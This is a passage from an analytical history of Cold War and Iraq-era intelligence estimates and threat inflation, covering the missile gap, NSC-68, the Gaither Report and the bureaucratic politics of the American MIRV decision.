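Blame for both missed threats and false alarms may also make advice vaguer without tilting it toward force. Tetlock and Mellers made up a typical estimate in which North Korea will "quite likely" continue its policy, but its succession raises the possibility of a sharp shift toward either confrontation or conciliation. No outcome could prove this estimate wrong. Readers may take "could" to mean 20 percent or 80 percent, so hawks and doves can both find support in the same sentence.

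### Iraq, 1991 and 2002

Before the 1991 Gulf War, American intelligence agencies underestimated the size and progress of Iraq's nuclear weapons program, as inspectors discovered after the war. The agencies had another failure to regret when they missed the September 11 plot. A year later, in a joint estimate of October 2002, they erred the other way. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program, but after the 2003 invasion American inspectors found no stockpiles of those weapons and no revived nuclear program.

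Accountability ping-pong would predict this order of events, but honest learning would also produce it. Iraq had hidden much of its weapons work from inspectors in the early 1990s, so an analyst who remembered this had good reason to think a hidden program more likely. Learning raises the analyst's estimate of p, while fear of blame lowers the threshold p must pass before the analyst warns. Both lead to more warnings, so someone who sees only the warnings can't tell whether the estimate or the threshold has changed.

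A third explanation, separate from blame and memory, is the way a question is framed. American analysts concluded that Iraq was importing aluminum tubes to build centrifuges for enriching uranium, although some evidence suggested, correctly, that the tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman suggests that asking how likely it was that Iraq was building nuclear weapons, without comparing the rival explanations, may have strengthened the analysts' tilt toward "yes".

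Betts later judged the estimate more favorably in his book *Enemies of Intelligence*. According to a review in The American Interest (2007), he considered the analysis dead wrong but "the proper estimate to make from the evidence then available", and he blamed the collection of intelligence more than the analysis. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Book Review* (2008) reports that Betts thought it would have been irresponsible to conclude that Iraq had no such weapons. In his view, a better report would have stressed that the evidence was circumstantial and the case weak, but it probably would not have stopped the war. He saw the war as above all a failure of policy, because an invasion would not have been justified even if Iraq had the weapons.

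If Betts is right, the agencies' best guess was reasonable, but they still inflated the threat by being too confident in it. Tetlock and Mellers note that such boldness was unusual. CIA director George Tenet's assurance that the case was a "slam dunk" was one of the few statements from a senior intelligence official that events could flatly disprove.

### The undercount of Soviet missiles

American estimates of Soviet forces in the 1960s are the strongest evidence against a constant tendency to over-warn. In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter tested the common claim that the United States invariably overestimated Soviet deployments. He compared 51 newly declassified predictions, each with a low and a high figure, with what the Soviet Union had deployed by the predicted dates. The predictions came from the annual reports in which secretaries of defense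 justified their budgets to Congress.

| Soviet weapon | Predictions | Midpoint too high | Average midpoint as a share of the actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 0 | 67% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 1 | 74% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 1 | 91% |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 0 | 77% |

Even the high figure reached the actual number in only 9 of the 51 cases. The errors look larger if one counts only missiles that the Soviet Union had not yet begun to build when the prediction was made. Actual growth averaged about three times the midpoint prediction for intercontinental missiles and about twice the prediction for submarine-launched ones.

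Wohlstetter chose these reports partly because the secretary had said that his high figures exceeded the highest in the national intelligence estimates. The Pentagon also used the predictions to defend its programs, so its officials had an obvious motive to exaggerate. Yet they underestimated for a decade, which is hard to explain if officials simply inflate threats to avoid blame for missing them or to win larger budgets.

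He cites both blame for an earlier false alarm and a mistake about how the Soviets thought. American officials had predicted a "missile gap", a Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles that never appeared, and the public embarrassment encouraged a swing toward underestimating Soviet forces. Many Americans also believed that about 200 missiles, enough to destroy the other side's cities, would deter an attack, and they assumed the Soviets agreed. In April 1965 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said there was no indication that the Soviets sought a nuclear force as large as America's. Soviet launchers then rose from 340 to 720 in a single year, according to the Pentagon's January 1968 count. These officials had erred in a dovish direction by projecting their own restraint onto a rival.

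The 51 predictions are weaker evidence than 51 independent predictions would be, because they come from about ten annual reports and most concern the same Soviet buildup. One mistaken belief could therefore account for most of the errors. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy*, Wohlstetter wanted to undermine the first US-Soviet agreement limiting strategic arms and President Nixon's policy of easing tensions with Moscow. That aim does not change the count, but it may have affected which decade and which weapons he counted.

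An essay in The New York Review of Books reached the opposite conclusion about the same era, that the Soviet threat had seldom turned out greater than the official "worst case". Wohlstetter's numbers contradict this for missiles and bombers in the 1960s, but the essay's example is a false alarm about Soviet missile defenses, which he did not count. American officials could have both underestimated Soviet missiles and overestimated Soviet missile defenses.

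Wohlstetter also questioned whether overestimates lead to arms buildups. An inflated estimate can support restraint. McNamara's main argument against a large American missile defense was that the Soviets could overwhelm it, so a larger estimate of the threat made the program look more futile.

### Team B

Wohlstetter ended his article by warning against a swing from understatement to the opposite extreme. In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, allowed outside experts to write a rival assessment of Soviet strategy using the intelligence agencies' secret evidence. The panel that studied Soviet aims, led by the historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. Its members already took a darker view of the Soviet Union than the official estimates did. They concluded that Soviet leaders sought superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. They also accused the official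 analysts, much as Wohlstetter had, of assuming that the Soviets thought like Americans.

Team B was a panel of pessimists, which limited what the exercise could show, because such a panel will move an estimate toward alarm whether or not the estimate was too low. Tetlock and Mellers recommend that rival camps agree beforehand on forecasts that could prove either side wrong, but Team B's claims about Soviet aims were not such forecasts.

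Estimates of Soviet weapons are easier to check than judgments of Soviet intentions, and by the 1970s some were too high. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) examines the fear that the growing Soviet missile force would threaten America's land-based missiles. Some intelligence projections of the 1970s gave the Soviet Union as many as 14,000 warheads on intercontinental missiles by the mid-1980s. When those projections were made, it was adding about 500 a year, which would have added only 5,000 in ten years, and its force never came near 14,000. Estimates had gone from too low to too high within about a decade, though the failed projection doesn't settle what Soviet leaders wanted.

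### How accurate the forecasts are

Larger sets of judgments give a better idea of how analysts err, but their results are also mixed. Friedman summarizes three studies of forecasts that intelligence analysts made on the job. In 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian government intelligence unit on the Middle East, David Mandel and Alan Barnes found underconfidence, meaning that the analysts were right more often than their stated probabilities implied. Nicholas Miller found that 199 judgments about the spread of nuclear weapons in US national estimates were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner found overconfidence on some subjects and underconfidence on others in 99 American forecasts.

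Friedman's own surveys found a much larger error. Statements that officials considered 90 percent likely were true 57 percent of the time, and 68 percent of the officials scored worse than they would have by answering "50 percent" to everything. On his reversed questions, the paired answers added up to 110 percent on average, and to more than 100 percent for 244 of 280 questions. The officials' careers were not at stake in these surveys, so fear of blame probably did not cause the tilt toward "yes". The Canadian analysts were writing for the government and hedged too much, which fits the idea that accountability makes analysts cautious in their claims, though the tasks differ too much for a firm comparison.

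Overconfidence can also lead officials to miss threats. Statements that Friedman's officials judged 10 percent likely to be true were true 32 percent of the time. If they judged threats the same way, a state that wanted warnings about any threat with at least a one in four chance would miss many of them. A state with a threshold of one in three would ignore threats that fell just short of it.

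## Cold War threat reports: NSC-68, the Gaither Report and the missile gap

An exaggerated warning does most harm when a government acts on it. American presidents received several alarming reports on Soviet power between 1950 and 1961, and large increases in American forces followed some of them. This does not prove that the reports caused the buildups, because the government might have done the same in response to the news alone.

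### NSC-68 and its four options

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the Communists won the Chinese civil war soon afterward. In January 1950 President Truman approved research on the hydrogen bomb, which several of his scientific advisors had opposed, and told his secretaries of state and defense to reexamine American strategy. Paul Nitze, a former investment banker who ran the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, led the work. His drafters included John Paton Davies, a China specialist, and Louis Halle, an academic. Truman Landon, an Air Force general, helped him present the results. By April they had written a report of about seventy pages, known by its file number, NSC-68.

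The National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950) described a Soviet Union that "seeks to impose its absolute authority over the rest of the world." It held that a defeat of free institutions anywhere was a defeat everywhere, which made every local contest a matter of American survival. It concluded that within four or five years the Soviet Union would be able to launch a devastating surprise atomic attack, so the United States needed much larger forces.

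NSC-68 listed four courses of action: continuing current policies, isolation, war, and a rapid buildup of the free world's political, economic and military strength. It rejected starting a war on the grounds that force was a last resort for a free society and could not end a conflict of ideas. It predicted that isolation would end in surrender or in a defensive war on bad terms, and argued that continuing current policies would lead to gradual withdrawal under Soviet pressure and so to isolation. That left only the buildup. The list did not include a smaller buildup or one limited to Europe.

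NSC-68 also left negotiation off its list, calling it "not a possible separate course of action." It said that any offer of a general settlement could, for some time, be only a tactic for winning public support and reducing the immediate risk of war. Even if Moscow accepted effective controls on both atomic and conventional weapons, it said, the United States would have to consider very carefully whether to agree. This amounts to control of the agenda, since a reader who accepted the list could hardly choose anything but the last option.

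The drafters also left out the cost, which Nitze and his colleagues thought should be about $50 billion a year, roughly four times the military budget. According to *NSC-68*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*, he admitted in 1953 that with such a figure in the paper "we never would have gotten the concurrences that we did get." He wanted the president to publish the paper to win support for higher spending, and argued that only 1 percent of the information in it was really secret. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, said its purpose was to "bludgeon the mass mind" of government, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*. Nitze seems to have believed in the danger, but he and Acheson wrote about it as advocates. Nitze had been more measured in a February memorandum. He did not think Moscow was plotting a surprise attack, only that it had become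 more willing to take risks that could lead to war by accident.

### Objections inside the government

George Kennan, Nitze's predecessor, thought Stalin had no grand design for world conquest and was afraid of overextending Soviet power. He considered NSC-68 too rigid, simplistic and militaristic, according to Northern Virginia Community College's *Notes on NSC-68*, which takes its account of him from Wikipedia. Charles Bohlen, another Soviet specialist, believed the Kremlin put its regime's survival first. Acheson overruled both men.

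Llewellyn Thompson told Acheson in *Draft report to the President and the State–Defense Staff study* that the European bureau agreed with most of the analysis but did not think the conclusions followed from it. William Schaub of the Bureau of the Budget objected that dividing the world into free and slave was too simple and that the drafters had neglected economic and social causes of communism's appeal.

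The paper's most powerful opponent was Louis Johnson, the secretary of defense, who had promised Truman to hold down costs. Nitze worked to isolate him with officers from the military services, which stood to gain from the paper, and classified parts of the draft partly to keep it from him. At a meeting on March 22, Johnson said he had learned of the draft only that morning, refused to hear its conclusions and stormed out.

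### The Korean War and the budget

Truman received NSC-68 on April 7, 1950, and did not approve it at first. The paper seemed likely to be discarded, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, until North Korea invaded South Korea on June 25. Truman then asked Congress for another $10 billion for the armed forces, and he signed the paper on September 30. After China entered the war that autumn, he asked for $16.8 billion more and for roughly twice as many troops, warships and air wings as in June. According to Teaching American History's *NSC 68*, the administration had requested less than $13 billion for the military services in the spring of 1950, and the figure passed $60 billion in 1951.

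The Korean War therefore accounts for the timing of the increases and probably for most of their size. NSC-68 had led to no increase in the eleven weeks before the invasion. But the war alone does not explain all of the spending. Military spending stayed far above its 1950 level after the 1953 armistice. Truman also asked for $4 billion in military aid, mostly for NATO countries, which makes more sense if officials saw the invasion as part of a worldwide Soviet campaign. NSC-68 had already given them that explanation, along with uses for the money well beyond Korea.

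The invasion of South Korea is modest evidence that Nitze was right. In February he had named Korea as a place where Moscow would test American resolve, but he had also named Indochina, Berlin, Austria and the United Nations. Soviet archives later showed that Stalin approved the attack, which supports Nitze's claim that the Soviets were taking more risks. His approval is weaker evidence that they had a design for world domination, which Kennan had disputed.

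### The Gaither Report

President Eisenhower wanted to hold down military spending, but in 1957 an expert panel told him he was spending far too little. The National Security Council had asked that April for a study of whether the government should build public shelters against nuclear attack, and the panel widened the subject to the whole problem of surviving a nuclear war. More than ninety people contributed, according to the *Editorial Note* by the State Department's Office of the Historian. H. Rowan Gaither, chairman of the Ford Foundation's board, led the panel until he fell ill. The industrialists Robert Sprague and William Foster then took over, and Nitze helped write the report.

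Gaither's Security Resources Panel delivered *Deterrence & Survival in the Nuclear Age* on November 7, 1957. The Soviet Union had flight-tested an intercontinental missile in August and launched its second satellite four days before the report. The panel's main forecast was that by 1959 or 1960, before the United States had many missiles of its own, a surprise missile attack could destroy most of the Strategic Air Command, the bomber force on which American retaliation depended.

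*Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), later reprinted by the Joint Committee on Defense Production, also put Soviet national product at more than a third of America's and growing 50 percent faster. It projected that even if the Soviet growth rate fell by half by 1980, the Soviet economy would be more than half the size of the American one. A rough check does not support this. If the Soviet economy started at 35 percent of the American one, American growth stayed at 4 percent a year, and Soviet growth fell steadily from 6 percent to 3, the Soviet economy would reach only about 39 percent of the American one by 1980. With no slowdown at all it would reach about 54 percent, so the projection holds only if the slowdown comes almost at the end.

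The panel recommended about $44 billion in new spending over five years, when the annual military budget was just under $40 billion. About $19 billion would go to more urgent measures, such as dispersing bombers, improving warning systems and building missiles faster. Most of the rest would pay for fallout shelters. In December the *Washington Post* wrote that the secret report portrayed a country in the gravest danger in its history. Senators demanded the text, but Eisenhower refused to release it. The report stayed secret until 1973, when *The New York Times* won its release on appeal to a committee chaired by Eisenhower's son John.

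Eisenhower accepted part of the advice. He sped up missile programs, put more bombers on alert and dispersed them to more bases, and asked Congress for a little over $1 billion extra in January 1958. He rejected the shelter program and most of the proposed spending. Since 1956 he had been seeing photographs from secret U-2 spy-plane flights over the Soviet Union, which few of the panel's members knew about. The flights covered too little territory to rule out a large missile force, but they had found no sign of one. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* credits Eisenhower and his last two defense secretaries with a more sophisticated grasp of the nuclear balance than many of their critics. As a former five-star general, Eisenhower was also harder for military experts to alarm than most presidents would have been.

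The panel's defenders can say that it had to plan for the worst case. War Room, a journal of the Army War College, calls the panel's work the epitome of worst-case planning and considers such planning necessary. A worst-case account becomes threat inflation when readers take it for what will probably happen, and the newspaper stories encouraged them to. But Soviet rockets had already frightened the public, and a month after the report the intelligence agencies reached an alarming forecast from their own evidence. A speaker at a 1976 hearing of the Joint Committee on Defense Production therefore overstated the panel's influence in saying that the report "invented the first missile gap."

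### The estimates of Soviet missiles

The "missile gap", the predicted Soviet lead in intercontinental missiles, followed a similar scare about bombers. In 1955 American estimators expected the Soviet Union to have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960, according to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022). In mid-1960 American intelligence agencies counted about 135, including tankers.

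The agencies made their forecasts in joint estimates. The CIA director approved these after discussion with the other agencies, and any agency could add a dissenting footnote. *SNIE 11-10-57*, a special estimate from December 1957, suggested that the Soviet missile program might be on a "crash" basis. It defined a substantial force as 500 missiles and estimated that the Soviets could have that many between mid-1960 and mid-1961.

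The majority's figure then fell, though it barely changed during 1960, when the Air Force raised its own. The table shows the forecasts for mid-1961, except for the last estimate, which describes the force in September.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority view | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | up to 500 missiles | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 launchers | 185 | low end of the range |
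| August 1960 | 150 | 200 | 50 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | at least 120 | "a few" |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | about 50 | 10–25 |
| **Actual number, mid-1961** | **4** | | |

The actual number comes from *Closing the Missile Gap* (Parkinson and Potter, 1975), a CIA history that used later analysis of the whole Soviet program. The longer-range forecasts differed more. The August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (reprinted by the Office of the Historian), includes forecasts for mid-1963, when the Soviets actually had 91 launchers. The CIA director expected 400, the Air Force 700, and the Army and Navy 200.

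The Air Force, which ran the bombers and most of the long-range missile programs, had the most to gain from a large Soviet threat. Its intelligence chief argued that Moscow would settle for nothing less than decisive superiority. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, saw a smaller threat. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate supported the short-term interests of the individual services. These interests can explain why the services disagreed, but even the Army and Navy forecast that month was twelve times too high, so something besides budgets must have misled all of them.

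### The 1960 election and the satellites

The dispute became public before anyone could settle it. In 1959 the secretary of defense told Congress that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor, Thomas Gates, said there was no gap, because the agencies now estimated what the Soviets intended to build instead of what they could build. It looked to senators as if the administration had changed its method to get a smaller number. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired a joint hearing that month, said the members would question CIA director Allen Dulles about this. Dulles answered that the new figures reflected more evidence as well as a new method. Meanwhile, the commander of the bomber force was saying publicly that the Soviets could destroy American retaliatory forces.

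John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in the autumn of 1960 and won a very close election. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) lists the scare among the influences on the result. Official estimates still pointed to a large Soviet force in 1961, so Kennedy was not inventing the danger. But the Soviet missile program had become a campaign issue when the evidence about it was weakest.

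That evidence improved quickly. In August 1960 the first successful Corona spy satellite returned film that covered far more territory than a U-2 could, though in less detail. By the summer of 1961 photographs had shown two missile complexes, and several suspected sites had turned out to be empty. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel who spied for the CIA and Britain, reported in May 1961 that the gap was a hoax. He said Khrushchev wanted to appear to have a huge missile force when he had practically none.

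In September the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. They explained the mistake in the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The first Soviet missile was powerful but too cumbersome to deploy widely, and Soviet leaders had probably decided around 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better one. With this information, they forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, which was about right. The Air Force still dissented and expected 250.

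### Whether the overestimate was reasonable

CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the agency's estimates "reasonable, although erroneous," and there is a good case for that. The Soviets tested a working intercontinental missile before the Americans did and kept testing it. They had also cut back their bomber program, apparently in favor of missiles. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that they had organized mass production of intercontinental missiles. A CIA paper accepted the claim that June, and it would have been risky to assume that he was bluffing. Analysts did not know that Soviet leaders had decided against wide deployment, and they could not tell from test launches how many missiles the Soviets planned to build.

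Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimating board, described the pressure on estimators in a February 1961 draft that appears in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). He called the evidence on production and deployment "fragmentary and equivocal" and said the agencies would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave them because the missile was too dangerous for them to say nothing. Fear of missing the threat could have pushed those numbers up, though Kent did not say that it had.

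The agencies were also right about Soviet medium-range missiles, which threatened Europe. In August 1960 they forecast 250 launchers for mid-1961, and in September 1961, with better evidence, they counted between 250 and 300. Estimators who habitually inflated Soviet strength should have overestimated these launchers too.

In a 2009 article in the *Journal of Strategic Studies*, Jonathan Renshon nevertheless treats the imaginary missile gap as a case of biased overestimation. Almost every forecast in the table was too high, which fits his view. Only the Army and Navy's "a few" in June 1961 came close. But the forecasts were hardly independent, because most of them followed from one mistaken belief, that the Soviets would deploy their first missile in large numbers. One mistaken belief could also explain most of the undercounts that Wohlstetter found later in the 1960s.

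The way analysts handled contrary evidence is more telling. By August 1959 the Soviets had carried out 25 missile tests, fewer than the 30 to 40 that a panel of outside experts had expected. The panel concluded that the program was proceeding at a "deliberate" pace, but still thought the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. In early 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites. It confirmed only the test range, and rated four others possible and none probable. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, calculated that a program of the forecast size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, but nobody could find signs of them.

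Most analysts replied that U-2 flights had not covered enough of the country, so a lack of evidence did not show a lack of missiles. The Army's intelligence chief objected in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate that setting aside this negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation." A rough calculation supports him. A force of 160 launchers, at eight to a complex, would need 20 complexes, and most of those due by mid-1961 would have been under construction by early 1960. If the photographs covered only a fifth of the possible territory and the complexes were scattered at random, the chance of missing all 20 would be 0.8 to the 20th power, or about 1 percent. If there were only two complexes, the chance of missing both would be 64 percent. The Soviets could have hidden their sites, which would make missing all 20 more likely, but finding nothing should still have lowered the estimate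 considerably.

According to the CIA's history, the estimators intended to make "relatively gradual adjustments" after 1957. Small steps protect an agency from looking erratic, but these kept the forecasts too high for longer than the evidence justified. The first forecast, in 1957, was a reasonable mistake. By 1960 the estimates had acquired a hawkish bias, because the agencies still included a large Soviet force that their own searches had failed to find.

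Assuming that the Soviets would act like Americans also contributed to the overestimates. The Strategy Bridge argues that estimators in the 1950s expected the Soviet Union to build the kind of bomber fleet the United States would have built. The same assumption contributed to a dovish error in the 1960s, when estimates were too low.

### Kennedy's buildup

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, and his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, examined the satellite photographs themselves soon after taking office. In February 1961 McNamara said there was no evidence of a large-scale Soviet effort to build intercontinental missiles, according to Military Wiki. In March Kennedy nevertheless asked Congress to speed up production of Polaris submarines and Minuteman missiles. In October, after the new estimate, Gilpatric announced that the United States was well ahead, but the buildup continued. By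 1967 the United States had 1,054 intercontinental missiles and 656 missiles on submarines. Eisenhower's last plans had called for roughly half as many Minutemen.

Kennedy therefore kept building missiles after the main public argument for doing so had been discredited. The buildup could still be defended without a gap, because American bombers sat on exposed bases and missiles in hardened silos or submarines were much harder to destroy in a surprise attack. That was a reason to replace vulnerable weapons with safer ones, but not by itself a reason to build more than a thousand land-based missiles when the Soviets had a handful. Politics probably explains some of the excess. Kennedy had promised to close the gap, the Air Force wanted several thousand Minutemen, and aides later recalled that McNamara settled on 1,000 because he thought Congress would not accept fewer.

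## Service interests and bureaucratic bargaining: the MIRV decision

The bureaucratic politics view predicts splits like the one in 1960 between the Air Force and its rivals over the size of the Soviet missile force. In this view, policy results from bargaining among agencies with their own interests, so a government can end up doing something that nobody in it planned. Graham Allison set out the view in *Essence of Decision* (1971), where he contrasted it with treating a government as one person weighing options. Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon and National Security Council official, developed it in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974). The view's best-known claim is that officials' positions depend on the offices they hold, or "where you stand depends on where you sit."

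Officials can favor their own service without being cynical. An admiral with thirty years at sea may sincerely believe that whatever strengthens the Navy strengthens the country. Halperin argued that a service protects what its leading officers regard as its real work, such as flying combat aircraft for the Air Force or controlling the seas for the Navy. It may resist a new weapon, even a well-funded one, if the program draws money away from that work.

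The American decision to put several warheads on each missile is a useful test because it multiplied the arsenal and the arguments inside the government are well documented.

### How a MIRV works and why it rewards striking first

A MIRV, or multiple independently targetable reentry vehicle, is one of several warheads that a single missile carries and sends to different targets. After the main rocket burns out, a small maneuvering stage releases the warheads one at a time and changes course between releases. An older design, the MRV, scattered its warheads around one target without aiming them separately.

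Several small warheads can do more damage than one large one. In 1967 Paul Nitze, the main author of NSC-68, compared for Congress ten 50-kiloton warheads with one 10-megaton warhead, which has twenty times their combined explosive power. The ten small warheads would destroy ten times as many airfields and other unprotected targets, and 1.2 to 1.7 times as many missile silos.

Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, and each warhead has a 60 percent chance of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys about 60 silos. The attacker then has no missiles left and the victim has 40, so striking first is foolish. If each missile carries three warheads, the attacker can fire 67 missiles and send two warheads to each silo. Each silo has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 chance of surviving, so the victim keeps about 16 missiles with 48 warheads, while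 the attacker still has 33 missiles with 99. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker needs to fire only 20 missiles for the same attack and has 800 warheads left against the victim's 160.

In a crisis, each government would know that whoever fired first would have the advantage, and that it could lose most of its missiles by waiting. The 60 percent figure is realistic for accurate warheads. Milton Leitenberg's *The Origin of MIRV* cites a calculation that a 50-kiloton warhead would have about a 62 percent chance of destroying a typical Soviet silo of the early 1970s if the missile's average miss was about an eighth of a mile. Three such warheads would have a 95 percent chance. The first MIRVs were less accurate, but the Air Force doubled the accuracy of its MIRVed missile during the 1970s.

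The example leaves out submarines, which an attacker can't easily find. Potter (1977), in *Coping with MIRV in a MAD World*, argued that MIRVs on submarines make deterrence more stable because they increase the number of warheads that would survive an attack. By 1969, submarine missiles made up almost 30 percent of the American force of long-range bombers and missiles, so a Soviet first strike could not have disarmed the United States. They made up less than 15 percent of the Soviet force, while land-based missiles made up about 75 percent. Soviet leaders therefore had more reason to fear American MIRVs than Americans would have had to fear Soviet ones.

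### The limit on missiles

The idea for MIRV began with a shortage of missiles. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, told the Senate in 1968 that planners had compared Soviet targets with the planned Minuteman force in 1961 and 1962 and found more targets than missiles. Splitting each missile's payload among several targets would let the same force cover more of them. At the time, the United States had about ten times as many long-range bombers and missiles as the Soviet Union, so the shortage depended on how many Soviet sites the planners thought they had to hit.

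*MIRV A Brief History* (1976), a technical history, explains that Defense Secretary McNamara's limit of 1,000 Minutemen directed most of the pressure for improvement toward each missile's payload. MIRVs let McNamara keep the limit while covering more targets. He also opposed the Joint Chiefs' demand for a nationwide missile defense, and missiles with many warheads gave him a good argument that such a defense would fail.

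The Pentagon made the main decisions in the autumn of 1964, when it chose to develop MIRVs for Minuteman and told the Navy to include them in the submarine missile that became Poseidon. Two years later, *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recommended spending $3.2 billion on a MIRVed Poseidon over five years, keeping 1,000 Minutemen, and putting MIRVs on 400 of them.

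### What the Air Force and the Navy wanted

Important parts of both the Air Force and the Navy resisted MIRVs, which both services should have welcomed if they simply wanted more firepower. Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long show this resistance in the Stimson Center's *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs*, drawing on Ted Greenwood's *Making the MIRV* (1975), a detailed study of the decision.

The bomber command preferred a few very large warheads and doubted that better accuracy would make up for smaller ones. Some officers distrusted the complicated mechanism. The Air Force staff saw that MIRVs would ruin their case for more Minutemen, and they accepted the new warheads only when that case was hopeless. McNamara's office helped win them over by agreeing to fund a separate warhead of several megatons. Officers who flew bombers worried that missiles would take money from aircraft. Leitenberg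 adds that the Joint Chiefs had strongly preferred a single large warhead until civilians such as Harold Brown, then a senior Pentagon official, persuaded them otherwise.

Most naval officers saw nuclear missiles as a distraction from fighting at sea and feared that Poseidon would take money from shipbuilding. Nitze, secretary of the Navy from 1963 to 1967, had to bring in outside pressure to get the missile approved.

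The Navy's Special Projects Office, which built the missiles, wanted Poseidon but not the ability to destroy silos. That would have required risky new technology and caused a quarrel with the Air Force. The office promised McNamara's staff to double the missile's accuracy, but only as a "goal", so that it could not be blamed for falling short. It then sponsored a study showing that a star-sighting guidance system would let a much smaller warhead destroy silos, and used the study to avoid developing a large warhead with the Air Force. It also sided with members of Congress who opposed weapons aimed at Soviet silos. They pressed President Nixon to say publicly that he did not want such weapons, and he had to abandon his plans for the guidance system.

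The MIRV record fits Halperin's version of the bureaucratic politics view better than the simplest version, in which each service asks for more of everything. The Air Force defended bombers and large missile forces, and the Navy defended ships. Civilians had to push both services toward a weapon that multiplied their firepower.

### The laboratories and the momentum of technology

The weapons laboratories influenced the decision less directly. York, Brown and Foster, the first three heads of Pentagon research, had each directed the Livermore weapons laboratory in California, so they understood small warheads and were well placed to recommend them. The laboratories did not necessarily cause the decision, because McNamara had his own reasons for it.

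Herbert York argued in SIPRI's *The Origins of MIRV* (1973) that nobody could have stopped MIRVs. He traced several separate lines of work that led to the same device, including a rocket stage for placing several satellites in different orbits. He concluded that blocking any one line would only have moved the work to another, and that several of the arguments for deployment would each have been enough on its own.

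Leitenberg thinks this confuses the ability to build a weapon with the decision to deploy it. The Soviet Union had also shown in the early 1960s that it could release a second vehicle from an orbiting spacecraft, yet it did not deploy MIRVs until the mid-1970s. He writes that "technology supplies the means, not the reasons." Morgan's (2000) master's thesis, *Factors promoting weapons research in cold war America*, puts more weight on scientists' drive to innovate, which Cold War funding allowed them to act on. That drive may explain the many ideas for new weapons, but not why the government deployed MIRVs while cancelling its long-range cruise missiles in the same period.

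### Soviet missile defenses as a reason

By the late 1960s, the usual public explanation for MIRVs was that the United States needed them to overwhelm the defenses the Soviet Union was building around Moscow. Foster and Melvin Laird, Nixon's first secretary of defense, both told senators that the program had not begun for that reason. When asked in 1969 whether MIRVs were a response to the Moscow system, Laird said that Congress had been funding the work before anyone knew the system existed.

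Soviet missile defenses still mattered to McNamara's case. In a late 1966 memorandum about missile defense, he told President Johnson that the United States had to plan for Soviet defenses around major cities by the early 1970s. He listed the MIRVed Minuteman among the steps to offset "actual or potential changes" in Soviet forces.

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty strictly limiting missile defenses, but the United States kept deploying MIRVs. Two years later James Schlesinger, then secretary of defense, said of MIRV in Senate committee testimony that the country "would not deploy it in the absence of ABM," meaning anti-ballistic missile defenses. He added that the Soviets might break the treaty. Krepon writes in *Why MIRV?* that advocates offered many reasons to see which would have the most effect. Soviet defenses were a real worry, but York was right on the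 narrower point that the program did not depend on them, since its advocates had enough other arguments.

### Testing during the arms talks

The United States began testing MIRVs in 1968, as it was preparing to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Herbert Scoville, a former CIA official, explained that a ban would have been much easier to verify before the tests were complete. Each side could observe the other's test flights from a distance, but nobody could tell from outside how many warheads a missile in its silo carried.

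Gerard Smith led the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the small agency responsible for arms control negotiations. In 1969 he argued for a MIRV ban and warned that limiting only some weapons would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels" (Kieninger 2016, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*). He also proposed that both sides suspend MIRV and MRV tests if the Soviet Union started no more missile launchers, according to a memorandum by Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs. Some State Department officials supported a MIRV ban, but the Pentagon and the White House opposed it. Opponents said the Soviets might already have tested MIRVs on their largest missile, the SS-9, though those tests turned out to be of unguided MRVs.

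Nixon and his national security advisor, Henry Kissinger, wanted to keep the American lead in technology. At the talks in Vienna, the United States proposed a ban on deploying MIRVs that would let it keep producing and storing them after it finished its tests. The Soviet Union proposed an unverifiable ban on production and deployment that would have let it test. Smith later wrote that cynics might suspect the two sides of cooperating to keep their MIRVs. The United States deployed its first MIRVed Minuteman missiles in mid-1970.

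Domestic politics affected the decision, but it is hard to say how much. William Hyland, a close aide to Kissinger, recalled that a MIRV ban "would have provoked a bloody fight inside the administration and in the Congress." But Krepon points out in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that Nixon and Kissinger were willing to offend hawks over relations with China and nationwide missile defense.

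### The Soviet response

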